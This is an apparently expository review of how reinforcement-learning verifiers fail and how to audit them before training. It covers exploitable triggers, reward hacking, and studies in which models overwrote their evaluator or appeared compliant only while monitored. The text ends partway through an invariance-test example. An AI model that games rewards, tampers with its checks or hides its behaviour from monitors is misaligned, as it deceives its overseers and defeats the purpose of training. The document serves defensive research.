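# Testing the robustness of a verifier before large-scale optimisation

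## What a verifier does and why its faults are sought before training

Language models now acquire many of their skills through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. A verifier is the program or model that takes a task and an output and returns this score, called the reward. For school mathematics, the verifier may be a short script that compares an answer with a key. For medical advice, it may be a second language model with a marking scheme. Verifiers make mistakes, and in large-scale training the model comes across outputs that are wrongly given high rewards, which training then reinforces. Developers therefore try to find a verifier's faults before training, when they can still be fixed by changing the verifier alone.

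### The training loop

A round of training begins with a task, such as a competition problem for which the developer has the answer. The policy (the model in training, viewed as a distribution over possible outputs) makes several attempts, called rollouts. The verifier scores each rollout, and an update then shifts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The next round samples from the updated policy.

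*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced a widely used update rule called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), describes training a model of only 7 billion parameters on about 144,000 questions. The policy produced 64 outputs for each question, so one pass over the set requires about 9.2 million scores. Nobody reads that many outputs, and for nearly all of them the verifier's score is the only judgement.

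The nominal reward is the score the verifier gives, and training maximises it. The intended task is what the designer wants done, whether or not the verifier checks for it. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that specifying the intended task involves a choice. If the designer wants valid reasoning, a correct answer reached through faulty steps is a false positive, meaning a wrong output that the verifier accepts. If the designer wants only the answer, the same output is fine. A false negative is a correct output that the verifier rejects.

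### Kinds of verifier

Answer checkers extract the final answer from a response, tidy its format and compare it with a reference by string matching, numerical tolerance or symbolic algebra. They err mostly by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, audited four such checkers and found that a full stop or line break after a correct answer could make a checker reject it.

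For code, the verifier is usually a test suite, which runs the model's program and compares the results with the expected ones. A suite tries a limited set of inputs, so a program that fails only on other inputs still passes. Gupta and Joshi cite Rajan's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software repair tasks. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled in the audit, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests even though it was known to be wrong.

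A reward model is a neural network that developers train on people's choices between pairs of responses to estimate how well people would like a new one. It learns to reward whatever tended to accompany approval in those pairs, such as length. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B against a reward model in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. Its average response grew from 142 to 341 tokens, while overlap with the reference summaries rose only from 22.8 to 24.1 on the ROUGE-L scale. Process reward models apply the same idea to each step of a chain of reasoning, and they tend to overrate wording that looks like careful reasoning. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi report, a policy trained against a process reward model lost 43% of its gain in reward once researchers rephrased its responses.

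Where no answer key or test exists, developers often use a language-model judge, which reads the response and returns a verdict. Judges lean towards acceptance, and some have approved a response that was just a colon. A rubric breaks the task into criteria for a judge to mark one at a time. This adds another kind of fault, because if the criteria leave out something that matters, the reward can be wrong even when the judge marks every criterion correctly. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, in which rubrics written without reference answers produced a policy that scored 32.0, against 35.9 for the alternative.

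### Where the faults enter

Gupta and Joshi locate verifier errors at four points in the loop. The first is the reference labels, which may be wrong before any checking begins. By the figures they collect, wrong references affect 11% of the solutions in HumanEval, a standard programming benchmark. The second is answer extraction, where a setting can matter as much as the code. Xin ran one library twice on the same correct answers, first set to read LaTeX (the notation in which models usually write mathematics) and then plain expressions. The two configurations gave different results on 49.9% of the pairs.

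The checker itself can also be faulty. One checker in Xin's audit tolerates a relative error of one part in ten thousand, which works for decimals but is too loose for large whole numbers. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the true answer was below 10,000, but at 10,000 and above it accepted every such answer for which it returned a verdict. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) lists other ordinary faults, including a maths checker that takes the first number anywhere in the response and a code checker that passes a program because it prints the expected text.

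Finally, a policy that can edit files or run commands may be able to access its own tests, in which case even flawless checking code offers no protection. Gupta and Joshi summarise an experiment in which Phi-4-mini, a small model, could overwrite its evaluator during training. The model ended with a hack rate of 99.9% and solved 1.2% of the problems.

Researchers disagree about whether a verifier's faults are bugs or a structural problem, and the answer affects how much testing can achieve. Ray treats the verifier as software with bugs. In Ray's experiments, stricter versions of three deliberately buggy verifiers wrongly accepted none of the generated test cases. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that the problem is structural. Any verifier, in their view, reduces an objective with many aspects to one score, so a valid proof and a fabricated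 one may score the same, and strong optimisation moves the policy towards whichever is easier to produce. Ray's result comes from toy tasks, such as simple arithmetic and reversing a string, where a program can specify the whole requirement. Finding and fixing bugs can remove nearly all the faults in such cases. It is hard to see how it could do so for medical advice scored against a rubric, where testing can at most show how large the remaining gap is between the score and the objective.

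### What one accepted error does to the update

GRPO does not use the raw reward. It compares each rollout with the other attempts at the same task, and the result is the rollout's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. When only the finished output earns a reward, *DeepSeekMath* gives every token in the output the same advantage. Training makes those tokens more probable in that context if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

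Take a hard problem whose answer is 20,160, and suppose that all eight rollouts get it wrong. One of them says 20,161, and the checker with the loose tolerance accepts it. The rewards are then one 1 and seven 0s. Their mean is 0.125 and their standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.125 \times 0.875} \approx 0.331$. The accepted answer receives $(1 - 0.125)/0.331 \approx +2.65$, and each of the others receives $(0 - 0.125)/0.331 \approx -0.38$. (The exact figures depend on how the software computes the standard deviation, a dependence that *OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy optimisation, notes for GRPO generally. With the sample formula, which divides by seven where the calculation above divides by eight, they come to +2.47 and −0.35.)

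Had the lone accepted answer been 20,160, every one of these numbers would be the same. Correctness appears nowhere in the formula.

The size of the push depends on how many rollouts in the group the verifier accepts:

| Accepted, of 8 | Advantage of each accepted rollout | Advantage of each rejected rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none accepted | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
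| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none rejected |

A false positive therefore gets its largest advantage on tasks the policy can rarely do, where no correct rollout also earns the reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces this to the division by the standard deviation, which is small when nearly all the answers in a group are wrong or nearly all are right. The advantage grows with group size, and with 64 rollouts and a pass-or-fail reward, a single false positive would receive about +7.94. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, which gives +0.875 and −0.125 in the eight-rollout case, so training still reinforces the false positive, but less strongly.

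A false positive also reduces the advantage that correct solutions receive. If one of the eight rollouts had been right and the verifier had accepted both it and the wrong one, each would have received +1.73, about a third less than the correct solution would have received if it alone had been accepted. If the verifier had rejected the right answer because of a stray full stop while accepting 20,161, training would have made the right answer less likely.

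A single such error changes little, because GRPO limits how far one update can move the policy and adds a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of a reference copy. Harm comes when the same error recurs and the policy can trigger it. The limit and the penalty apply whether or not an answer was right, so they also slow real learning.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a developer cannot, in general, tell from the training logs alone whether a verifier is accepting wrong answers. They consider a fixed pass-or-fail verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Training against it maximises the probability of acceptance, so accepted wrong answers count as much as right ones. For a given verifier, the training record, including prompts, outputs, rewards and gradients, has the same distribution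 whether all the accepted answers are right or some are wrong. An alarm that uses only this record will therefore go off equally often in both cases, and a rising reward curve alone is not evidence for either. The result does not apply to a person who knows the subject and reads some rollouts, or to a reference verifier (a more trusted judge of the intended task), because both bring in information from outside the record.

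### Reasons for testing first

The plainest reason to look for a verifier's faults before training is that they can waste a run or leave the model worse. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a model of 4 billion parameters to explain access-control decisions, a setting in which a program can compute exactly which reasons mattered. One of their verifiers checked only whether the response named the right decision. Almost every response did, so whole groups earned identical rewards, as in the last row of the table above, and 137 of the 150 training steps carried no learning signal. A second verifier checked whether the cited reasons were sufficient for the decision but did not penalise superfluous ones, and the policy learned to add them. Its nominal reward ended at 0.940, while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The true score also fell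 in all ten replication runs, though the size of the original drop did not replicate.

Checks that involve no training take little computation by comparison. Arunkumar and colleagues had measured both faults beforehand on constructed explanations, without a policy model. The decision-only verifier did no better than chance at ranking a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one. Xin collected 307,420 verdicts on five machines without graphics processors, and Ray's experiments ran locally in plain Python.

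A second reason is that repairing the verifier does not undo what the policy has learned. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled study by Egashira and colleagues in which a trusted judge took over the scoring at regular intervals. When the judge scored every second step, performance did not collapse, but the policy kept producing the output that had triggered the false reward. A policy can also acquire such habits before reinforcement learning begins. Khalifa and colleagues first trained six models on another model's worked solutions, of which only 1.2% contained hacking, and two of the six began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. A verifier that worked with one starting model may therefore fail with another, so it makes sense to test it against the model that will be trained with it.

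The most serious reason to look for a verifier's faults before training is that a model that learns to exploit them may also misbehave in other settings. In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that reward hacking in production training environments led to misaligned behaviour in safety evaluations and realistic agentic tasks, according to the summary in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026). Beigi and colleagues write that some models appeared compliant under monitoring but pursued other objectives when unobserved. Eshuijs and colleagues caution that the study is hard to reproduce because it used closed models and gave few training details.

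Some evidence from open models supports this. Beigi and colleagues trained a model to game only code tests and found that its sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy, rose by 22.5% even though sycophancy was not rewarded. The model was built as an attacker and was also rewarded for evading a detector, so ordinary training may not produce the same increase.

A developer also cannot count on a well-behaved starting model to make up for a weak verifier. Eshuijs and colleagues trained 11 open models in three settings where harmful or flattering advice could win over some simulated users. Larger models exploited those users less in a life-coaching setting (a rank correlation of −0.84 with model size) but more in general advice and political discussion (+0.81 and +0.72). Scores on most safety benchmarks did not predict which models would exploit users.

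Testing before a large run combines three activities. Developers probe for exploits, which are ways of earning the reward without doing the task. They also raise optimisation pressure in steps, selecting or training outputs more and more strongly for nominal reward, because a fault that never shows in a fixed set of outputs may appear once optimisation pushes a policy towards it. Finally, they measure divergence from the intended task by scoring the same outputs with a reference verifier. Ray did all three on a small scale, using mutated answers to expose false positives in a buggy maths verifier, running repeated rounds of search that favoured whatever that verifier rewarded, and scoring the results with a stricter verifier. By the last round, the average reward was 0.967, while correctness measured with the stricter verifier was 0.154.

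## Which verifier errors an optimiser can exploit

A verifier that accepts one wrong answer in twenty may barely affect a training run or may ruin the model, depending mostly on whether the policy can cause the errors. Random errors dilute the reward, but training usually still works. If the policy can trigger an error by writing something in particular, such as a certain word, training can reinforce that behaviour.

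### Error rates and Youden's J

The false-positive rate, $\rho^+$, is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts. The false-negative rate, $\rho^-$, is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. Youden's J combines the two:

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

A perfect verifier has a J of 1. A verifier that accepts right and wrong outputs at the same rate has a J of 0, whether it accepts outputs at random or accepts everything. A negative J means the verifier accepts wrong outputs at a higher rate than right ones.

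When errors are random, J is the factor by which they shrink the learning signal. An error is random in this sense if its probability depends only on whether the output is correct. A correct output then earns $1 - \rho^-$ on average, and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$. If $r_i^*$ is the reward that rollout $i$ deserves (1 or 0) and $\tilde r_i$ is the reward it gets, one formula covers both cases:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r_i] = \rho^+ + J\,r_i^*$$

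GRPO subtracts the mean reward of the group. On average this mean is $\rho^+ + J\mu^*$, where $\mu^*$ is the share of correct rollouts in the group. The term $\rho^+$ cancels, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r_i - \tilde\mu] = J\,(r_i^* - \mu^*)$$

Suppose a verifier has a false-positive rate of 0.05 and a false-negative rate of 0.10, so that J = 0.85, and it scores a group of eight rollouts, two of which are correct. With a perfect verifier, the correct rollouts would score 0.75 above the group mean and the wrong ones 0.25 below it. With the noisy verifier, a correct rollout scores 0.90 on average and a wrong one 0.05, so the expected group mean is 0.2625. Correct rollouts are then on average 0.6375 above the mean and wrong ones 0.2125 below it, which is 85% of the original distances. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which lowers the factor slightly, to about 0.84 for a large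 group with the same share of correct rollouts.

### What random errors do to a training run

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, extended this reasoning from one update to a whole run. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy gets a given problem wrong. In the simplest version of their model, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, $p$ changes during training according to

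$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction. If J is above zero, $p$ falls towards zero and the policy learns the task. If J is zero, nothing moves on average, and if J is negative, the policy unlearns whatever it could do. Noise that leaves J positive only slows the approach. Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed, and they call this "rate, not fate".

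The result holds only if the policy sometimes solves the problem and training has no KL penalty. If the policy never solves the problem, training has no correct answer to reinforce, so $p = 1$ is a fixed point. With a KL penalty, the policy settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull of the reference copy. A smaller J moves that balance towards the reference, so noise lowers the final accuracy as well as slowing training.

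To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems without a KL penalty and flipped the test results at random. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems at the first attempt.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
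| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% |

Learning changed direction where the theory predicted. The claim about the endpoint is less certain, because the noisy runs were still behind the clean one when training stopped.

The two runs with a J of 0.3 also had different results, and the one with false positives did worse. The standard deviation of the rewards may explain why. On a problem that the policy solves 12.8% of the time, a verifier with only false negatives accepts very few rollouts, so the standard deviation is small and the advantages are larger. A verifier that accepts 70% of wrong answers produces rewards that vary a lot. For groups of eight, the average gap in advantage between correct and wrong rollouts is about 0.75 with the false negatives and 0.60 with the false positives.

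Lv and colleagues (2025) found a similar tolerance in mathematics. According to Gupta and Joshi, Lv's team reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which lowers J to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. The model did not learn when the rewards were reversed on half the questions, where J is zero. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, even though J was 0.4 and the theory predicts slow progress at worst.

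The most careful measurements of this tolerance come from Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems from MBPP, with 16 attempts per problem and a reward equal to the share of unit tests passed. Each time a problem came up, they reversed the results of all 16 attempts together with a set probability. At every rate they tried up to 20%, the average score late in training stayed within one percentage point of the 0.890 reached without reversals. The loss was about 2 points at 30%. The best score of the run dropped by 8 points at 40% and by 30 points at 50%. With three to six runs per setting and 90 validation problems, the small differences are within the margin of uncertainty. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Plesner and colleagues say that their figures do not establish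 a general threshold.

Training tolerated errors less well when they hit individual attempts rather than whole groups. Reversing 10% of whole groups gave a best score of 0.891, against 0.900 for the clean run, while reversing 10% of individual attempts gave 0.864 (from only two runs). J is 0.8 in both cases, so the difference is probably due to how the errors are spread across groups. Reversing whole groups leaves 90% of them untouched, whereas reversing individual attempts puts at least one false score into about 81% of groups of 16.

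The effect of verifier errors also depends on the training setup. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues in which random errors lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model. Those runs had a fixed budget and a KL penalty but lacked GRPO's usual limit on update size. Restoring that limit recovered about 6 points.

In all these experiments, the researchers placed the errors without regard to what the policy wrote. Plesner and colleagues also tried two language models as judges, which predicted whether each program would pass its tests. A judge's errors can depend on the program. With a judge of 30 billion parameters, the policy reached 0.871. With a judge of 4 billion, it peaked at 0.704 and then declined to 0.652, while the judge's own scores kept rising. Both judges recognised more than 90% of the correct programs they saw, so wrongly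 rejected programs do not explain the gap. The smaller judge's approvals were less reliable. Plesner and colleagues did only one training run with each judge and did not identify any particular exploit.

### Systematic errors and exploitable ones

A systematic error recurs whenever the task or the output has a particular property, called the error's trigger. Examples include the checker in Xin's audit that accepted answers off by one when the correct answer was a large whole number, and a judge that approves any output beginning with a confident phrase.

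A policy can exploit a systematic false positive only if it can produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it, so exploitability depends on both the verifier and the policy. Some systematic errors don't meet this condition. If the answer key is wrong for certain questions, the error recurs each time those questions come up, but the policy doesn't control which questions it gets. In experiments that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers the model itself had given. The average drop in score across five mathematics benchmarks rose steadily with the share replaced, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

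In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test of the distinction. They used sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because a program can determine the correct answers exactly. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each of the 500 steps used 64 fresh problems with four attempts at each. Both models began with a reward of about 0.2, and the problems were easy enough that training with a clean verifier could raise it to about 0.9.

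They added one fault at a time to this clean verifier. Random faults flipped 20% or 50% of the verdicts on wrong answers or on correct ones. Systematic false negatives rejected correct answers because of how the policy had written them. One version rejected any correct response that contained the LaTeX mark opening a displayed formula, another rejected any that lacked the mark, and an extreme version rejected everything in English. There were two main kinds of systematic false positive. One accepted wrong answers within 10% or 100% of the true value, and the other accepted any response containing a chosen word.

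Egashira and colleagues sort the resulting runs by what happened to the true reward, which a perfect verifier would have given. In an ideal run, the verifier makes almost no errors. In a delayed run, the true reward lags behind the ideal curve but ends at a similar level. In a plateau, it rises and then settles clearly lower. In a collapse, it eventually falls, in the worst cases to the level of guessing. The table shows how often the trained models solved new problems at the first attempt.

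| Fault in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
| Random, accepts 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Random, rejects 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers with the formula mark | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
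| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

"Delay" understates the effect on OLMo3-7B, which finished more than 13 points below the clean run when half its correct answers were rejected. Qwen lost 3.4 points when the verifier accepted half of all wrong answers at random, but it lost 21 points or nearly everything when a single word could trigger acceptance. The plateaus and collapses recurred over three random seeds, with two other update rules and in a 32-billion-parameter model. A plateau is not necessarily stable, since in one run with a different update rule the true reward stayed level until around step 200 and then began to fall.

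The tolerance for near misses illustrates how accuracy can plateau. By about step 50, the verifier was accepting almost every wrong answer the policy gave, because almost all of them fell within the tolerance. Nearly every rollout in a group then earned the same reward, which left almost no learning signal, so the policy's accuracy barely changed.

### Why "Certainly" and "python" ended differently

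Both words guaranteed the reward, but the policy trained with "Certainly" still solved more than half of the problems, while the one trained with "python" solved almost none. Egashira and colleagues examined the responses and found that the policy had picked up the style in which each word normally appears, rather than just inserting the word into its usual working. With "Certainly", it opened with the word and then worked through the sum, mostly correctly. With "python", it wrote a short program, invented an output and reported that number. For the sum quoted earlier, whose answer is 79.637, it gave −33.054.

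Early in training, ordinary step-by-step working was right, and so rewarded, about a fifth of the time, while a response in the Python style was rewarded every time. Training therefore made ordinary working less likely, including the correct attempts that training with a clean verifier would have reinforced. Responses in the "Certainly" style still included the working, so the only loss was the pressure to improve it.

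To measure this difference in advance, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$. They collect the outputs that contain the trigger, $S_t$, and average the advantages that a perfect verifier would give them:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

A positive value means outputs with the trigger tend to be better than the others in their group, and a negative value means they tend to be worse. The second quantity they consider is how often the trigger appears before training. They sampled 10,240 responses from the untrained model, picked three-word phrases that occurred in 5% to 15% of them, and trained a separate model with each of about 60 phrases as the trigger.

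Common phrases led to collapse when their conditional advantage was negative and usually to a plateau when it was positive. Rarer phrases with a positive conditional advantage could still spread, because training on correct answers made them more frequent anyway. Those with a negative conditional advantage tended to die out before they did any harm.

Gupta and Joshi summarise the finding in a single predictor, the conditional advantage multiplied by the initial frequency. Because a perfect verifier's advantages average zero over each group, this product equals the covariance between containing the trigger and doing the task well. It therefore indicates roughly how strongly clean training would push the trigger's frequency up or down at the start. But four of the runs show that the product does not rank the damage correctly.

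| Trigger phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Product | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | −0.017 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | −0.008 | 0.89 |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 0.011 | 0.72 |
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 0.033 | 0.68 |

As the product of conditional advantage and frequency rises, the final reward goes from almost nothing to nearly perfect and then falls again. The two negative phrases have almost the same conditional advantage but different frequencies, and one led to collapse while the other did no damage. With "reason step by", the policy ended up repeating its own instructions over and over. Egashira and colleagues keep the two factors separate, which seems more useful, because the sign of the conditional advantage suggests which kind of failure to expect and the frequency suggests whether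 a harmful trigger will take hold.

### Cases on the boundary

An error whose trigger works only half the time is still systematic, because it depends on what the policy wrote as well as on chance. Egashira and colleagues tested this with the word "python" as the trigger. When the word earned the reward in 50% of cases, the policy did not exploit it and training was close to ideal. At 80%, training was much slower but did not fully collapse, and the Qwen model began to decline but recovered from about step 100.

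Gupta and Joshi say the half-working trigger was harmless because its conditional advantage was low. That cannot be the whole reason, because conditional advantage comes from the true reward and does not change with how reliably the trigger works. Comparing average rewards fits the results better. A Python-style response is nearly always wrong, so it averages about 0.5 if the trigger works half the time and 0.8 if it works four times in five. A policy that has learned the arithmetic gets more than either, about 0.86 for Qwen and 0.94 for OLMo, but less than the 1.0 from a trigger that never fails. This explains where the runs ended, but not why the policy did not exploit the half-working trigger at the start, when its arithmetic averaged only 0.2.

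In a second case, the policy never produces the trigger. Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model. The verifier had the same flaw that had destroyed the other two models, but this model never wrote "python" during training, and its run looked like one with a clean verifier. When the verifier accepted near misses, however, the instruction-tuned model collapsed at almost every tolerance, whereas the base models had only plateaued.

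Some verifier errors are exploited only sometimes because their triggers are hard to hit. When the verifier accepted wrong answers whose length fell within a certain interval, the policy mostly failed to target that interval, and the false-positive rate usually stayed below 0.3. Wider intervals were easier to exploit, as was an interval around 300, which is close to the length that responses reach under a clean verifier.

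A policy can learn to avoid some false negatives. The verifier that rejected all English began with a false-negative rate near 1 and would have looked useless in a static audit. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then learned the arithmetic, though later than they would have otherwise. This is only a delay if the intended task is just to get the sum right. If the designer also wanted answers the user could read, the false negatives taught the policy unintended behaviour that a score based on the final number will not reveal. When the policy cannot avoid the false negatives, because the verifier rejects every answer in some subject, it gets no learning signal there and training in that subject cannot get past a plateau.

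### Why a low error rate does not make a verifier safe

The results on random noise invite an argument that a developer could easily make after a successful audit:

1. The verifier errs on only a small share of the policy's present outputs.
2. It will err about as rarely during training.
3. As long as errors are rare, J is well above zero, and updates on average favour correct outputs.
4. Training will therefore end about where a perfect verifier would have taken it, if perhaps more slowly.

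An audit can establish the first premise. The third holds for random errors, and the conclusion then follows if there is enough training and no KL penalty. The second premise fails because an error rate describes a verifier on a particular collection of outputs, and training changes the outputs. This change doesn't matter if the errors are random, because they then occur at one fixed rate on correct outputs and another on incorrect outputs. But if a trigger in the output causes the errors, the error rate rises as the policy learns to produce the trigger. Egashira and colleagues report complete collapse with a verifier whose false-positive rate was very low at the start of training.

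A verifier that accepts fewer wrong answers is not necessarily safer. Egashira and colleagues halved the tolerance of the verifier that accepted near misses, so that it accepted errors on only one side of the true answer. The new verifier accepted strictly fewer wrong answers but produced worse policies, especially with OLMo, probably because it rewarded consistently guessing too high or too low.

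One possible defence is to measure J repeatedly during training, and Rad and colleagues do allow for error rates that change over time. This would have caught the near-miss verifier, whose J fell almost to zero as the policy reached its plateau, but it would not have given the right forecast for the "python" verifier. That verifier never rejected a correct answer, so its J was one minus the false-positive rate, which cannot be negative. The theory therefore predicted that accuracy would at worst stay flat, but it fell from about 20% to less than 1%. An exploitable error also violates the theory's third premise, that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass. Here, wrong answers with the trigger always passed and the rest never did.

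The argument still holds where the policy cannot steer the errors. Some natural false positives may be of this kind. For example, Gupta and Joshi mention a leaky set of code tests whose false positives did not become more common over 800 steps.

### How far the evidence reaches

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that the structure of a verifier's errors determines what kind of outcome a run has, and the error rate determines how much harm the errors do within that kind. Results from verifiers with unplanted faults support this conclusion. When researchers trained a policy against a judge that gave too much credit for the opening words of an argument, 94.26% of the policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". Policies can also take time to discover an exploitable error. In another study, researchers gave judges eight artificial biases, and policies began to exploit six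 of them after 68 to 478 steps but never exploited the other two.

The evidence is narrow, though. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. The models rarely exceed 32 billion parameters, most of the tasks are mathematical, and none of the studies trains agents that work through long tasks with tools. The reliance on Qwen is a problem because these models can improve even when the rewards carry no information. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse. Researchers dispute the reason, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B may have seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete the text of 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Some of the apparent tolerance for noise could therefore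 come from what a model already knew.

The arithmetic experiments avoid that difficulty, since the problems were newly generated and the plateaus and collapses also appeared in OLMo. But Egashira and colleagues wrote the faults themselves and mostly studied them one at a time. Real verifiers are likely to have several at once, and these can interact in ways that are hard to predict. When the researchers combined the rejection of English with the "Certainly" trigger, giving the rejection precedence where both applied, Qwen switched to Chinese, stopped writing "Certainly" and was only delayed. OLMo collapsed completely when trained against the same verifier.

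## Measuring divergence from the intended task

In the arithmetic experiments, a program could compute the reward that each output deserved. Most training runs, such as those for software repair or medical advice, have no such program. Their developers have to measure divergence from a reference verifier instead, and that verifier has faults of its own.

### Error rate, gap and regret

Let $r$ be the nominal reward for an output and $r^*$ the reward that a perfect judge of the intended task would give. Let $R(\pi)$ and $R^*(\pi)$ be the averages of $r$ and $r^*$ over tasks and over the outputs of a policy $\pi$.

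The simplest measure is the verifier's error rate on the policy's own outputs. For a pass-or-fail verifier, this is the probability that $r$ and $r^*$ differ on an output from $\pi$. Outputs from another model can give a very different figure. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a verifier without reference answers caught 68% of wrong outputs from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one. The verifier also rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

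The reward-correctness gap is the difference between the two averages:

$$G(\pi) = R(\pi) - R^*(\pi)$$

With pass-or-fail rewards, the gap between nominal and true reward equals the share of outputs that are wrong but accepted minus the share that are correct but rejected. The two kinds of error can cancel, so if a verifier wrongly accepts 10% of all outputs and wrongly rejects another 10%, the gap is zero even though the error rate is 20%. Whether the gap widens during training is more informative than its size at any one time, because a widening gap means nominal reward is rising faster than true reward.

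Regret is the true reward lost by optimising the verifier instead of the task. If $\hat\pi$ is the policy that training against the verifier produces, then

$$\text{Regret} = \max_{\pi'} R^*(\pi') - R^*(\hat\pi)$$

Developers rarely know the best achievable policy, so they compare $\hat\pi$ with the starting policy or with one trained against a better verifier. A small gap between the verifier's reward and the true reward does not imply small regret. Suppose a verifier rejects every correct answer in geometry and the policy stops solving geometry problems. Both rewards are then zero on those problems, so the gap is zero, but the regret includes the true reward lost by no longer solving them.

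### Stricter checkers and hidden tests

The easiest reference to obtain is a stricter version of the same check. For code, this usually means a larger test suite that is not used in training. Expanding HumanEval's tests 80-fold lowered measured pass rates by as much as 28.9%, according to Gupta and Joshi. Extra tests take little compute to run, but good ones are hard to write. Of the tests that language models wrote for software repair tasks, 61.9% wrongly rejected the known correct patch. Even careful extensions can reject correct programs. Extended tests for MBPP rejected many programs that the original tests had accepted, but inspection found that only about half of those programs were wrong.

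Strict answer checkers have a similar weakness. On mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accept are correct, but the checkers accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers. On general science questions, they accept 35% to 58% of correct answers. A developer who used such a checker as the reference would attribute the reference's mistakes to the verifier. If a policy answers half of the science questions correctly, a verifier that makes no errors gives an average reward of 0.5. A reference that accepts half of the correct answers gives 0.25, so the developer would measure a gap of 25 points that comes entirely from the reference.

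Formal proof checkers are stricter still, but they cannot check whether a formal statement expresses the intended problem. The kernel of Lean, a widely used proof system, certifies only that a proof establishes the statement. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that produced 4,833 findings across five formal-proof benchmarks, including statements that were vacuously true and others that nobody could prove.

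### Invariance tests

An invariance test changes a task in a way that should leave a good answer valid, then checks whether the answer still passes. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) presents one for logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The task is to find a rule that explains the labels. In the paper's simplest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. The intended answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car.

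The usual verifier for these puzzles checks only whether an answer gives every train the right label. It therefore accepts an answer that contains no rule and just lists the labels, stating that train0 goes east and train1 goes west.

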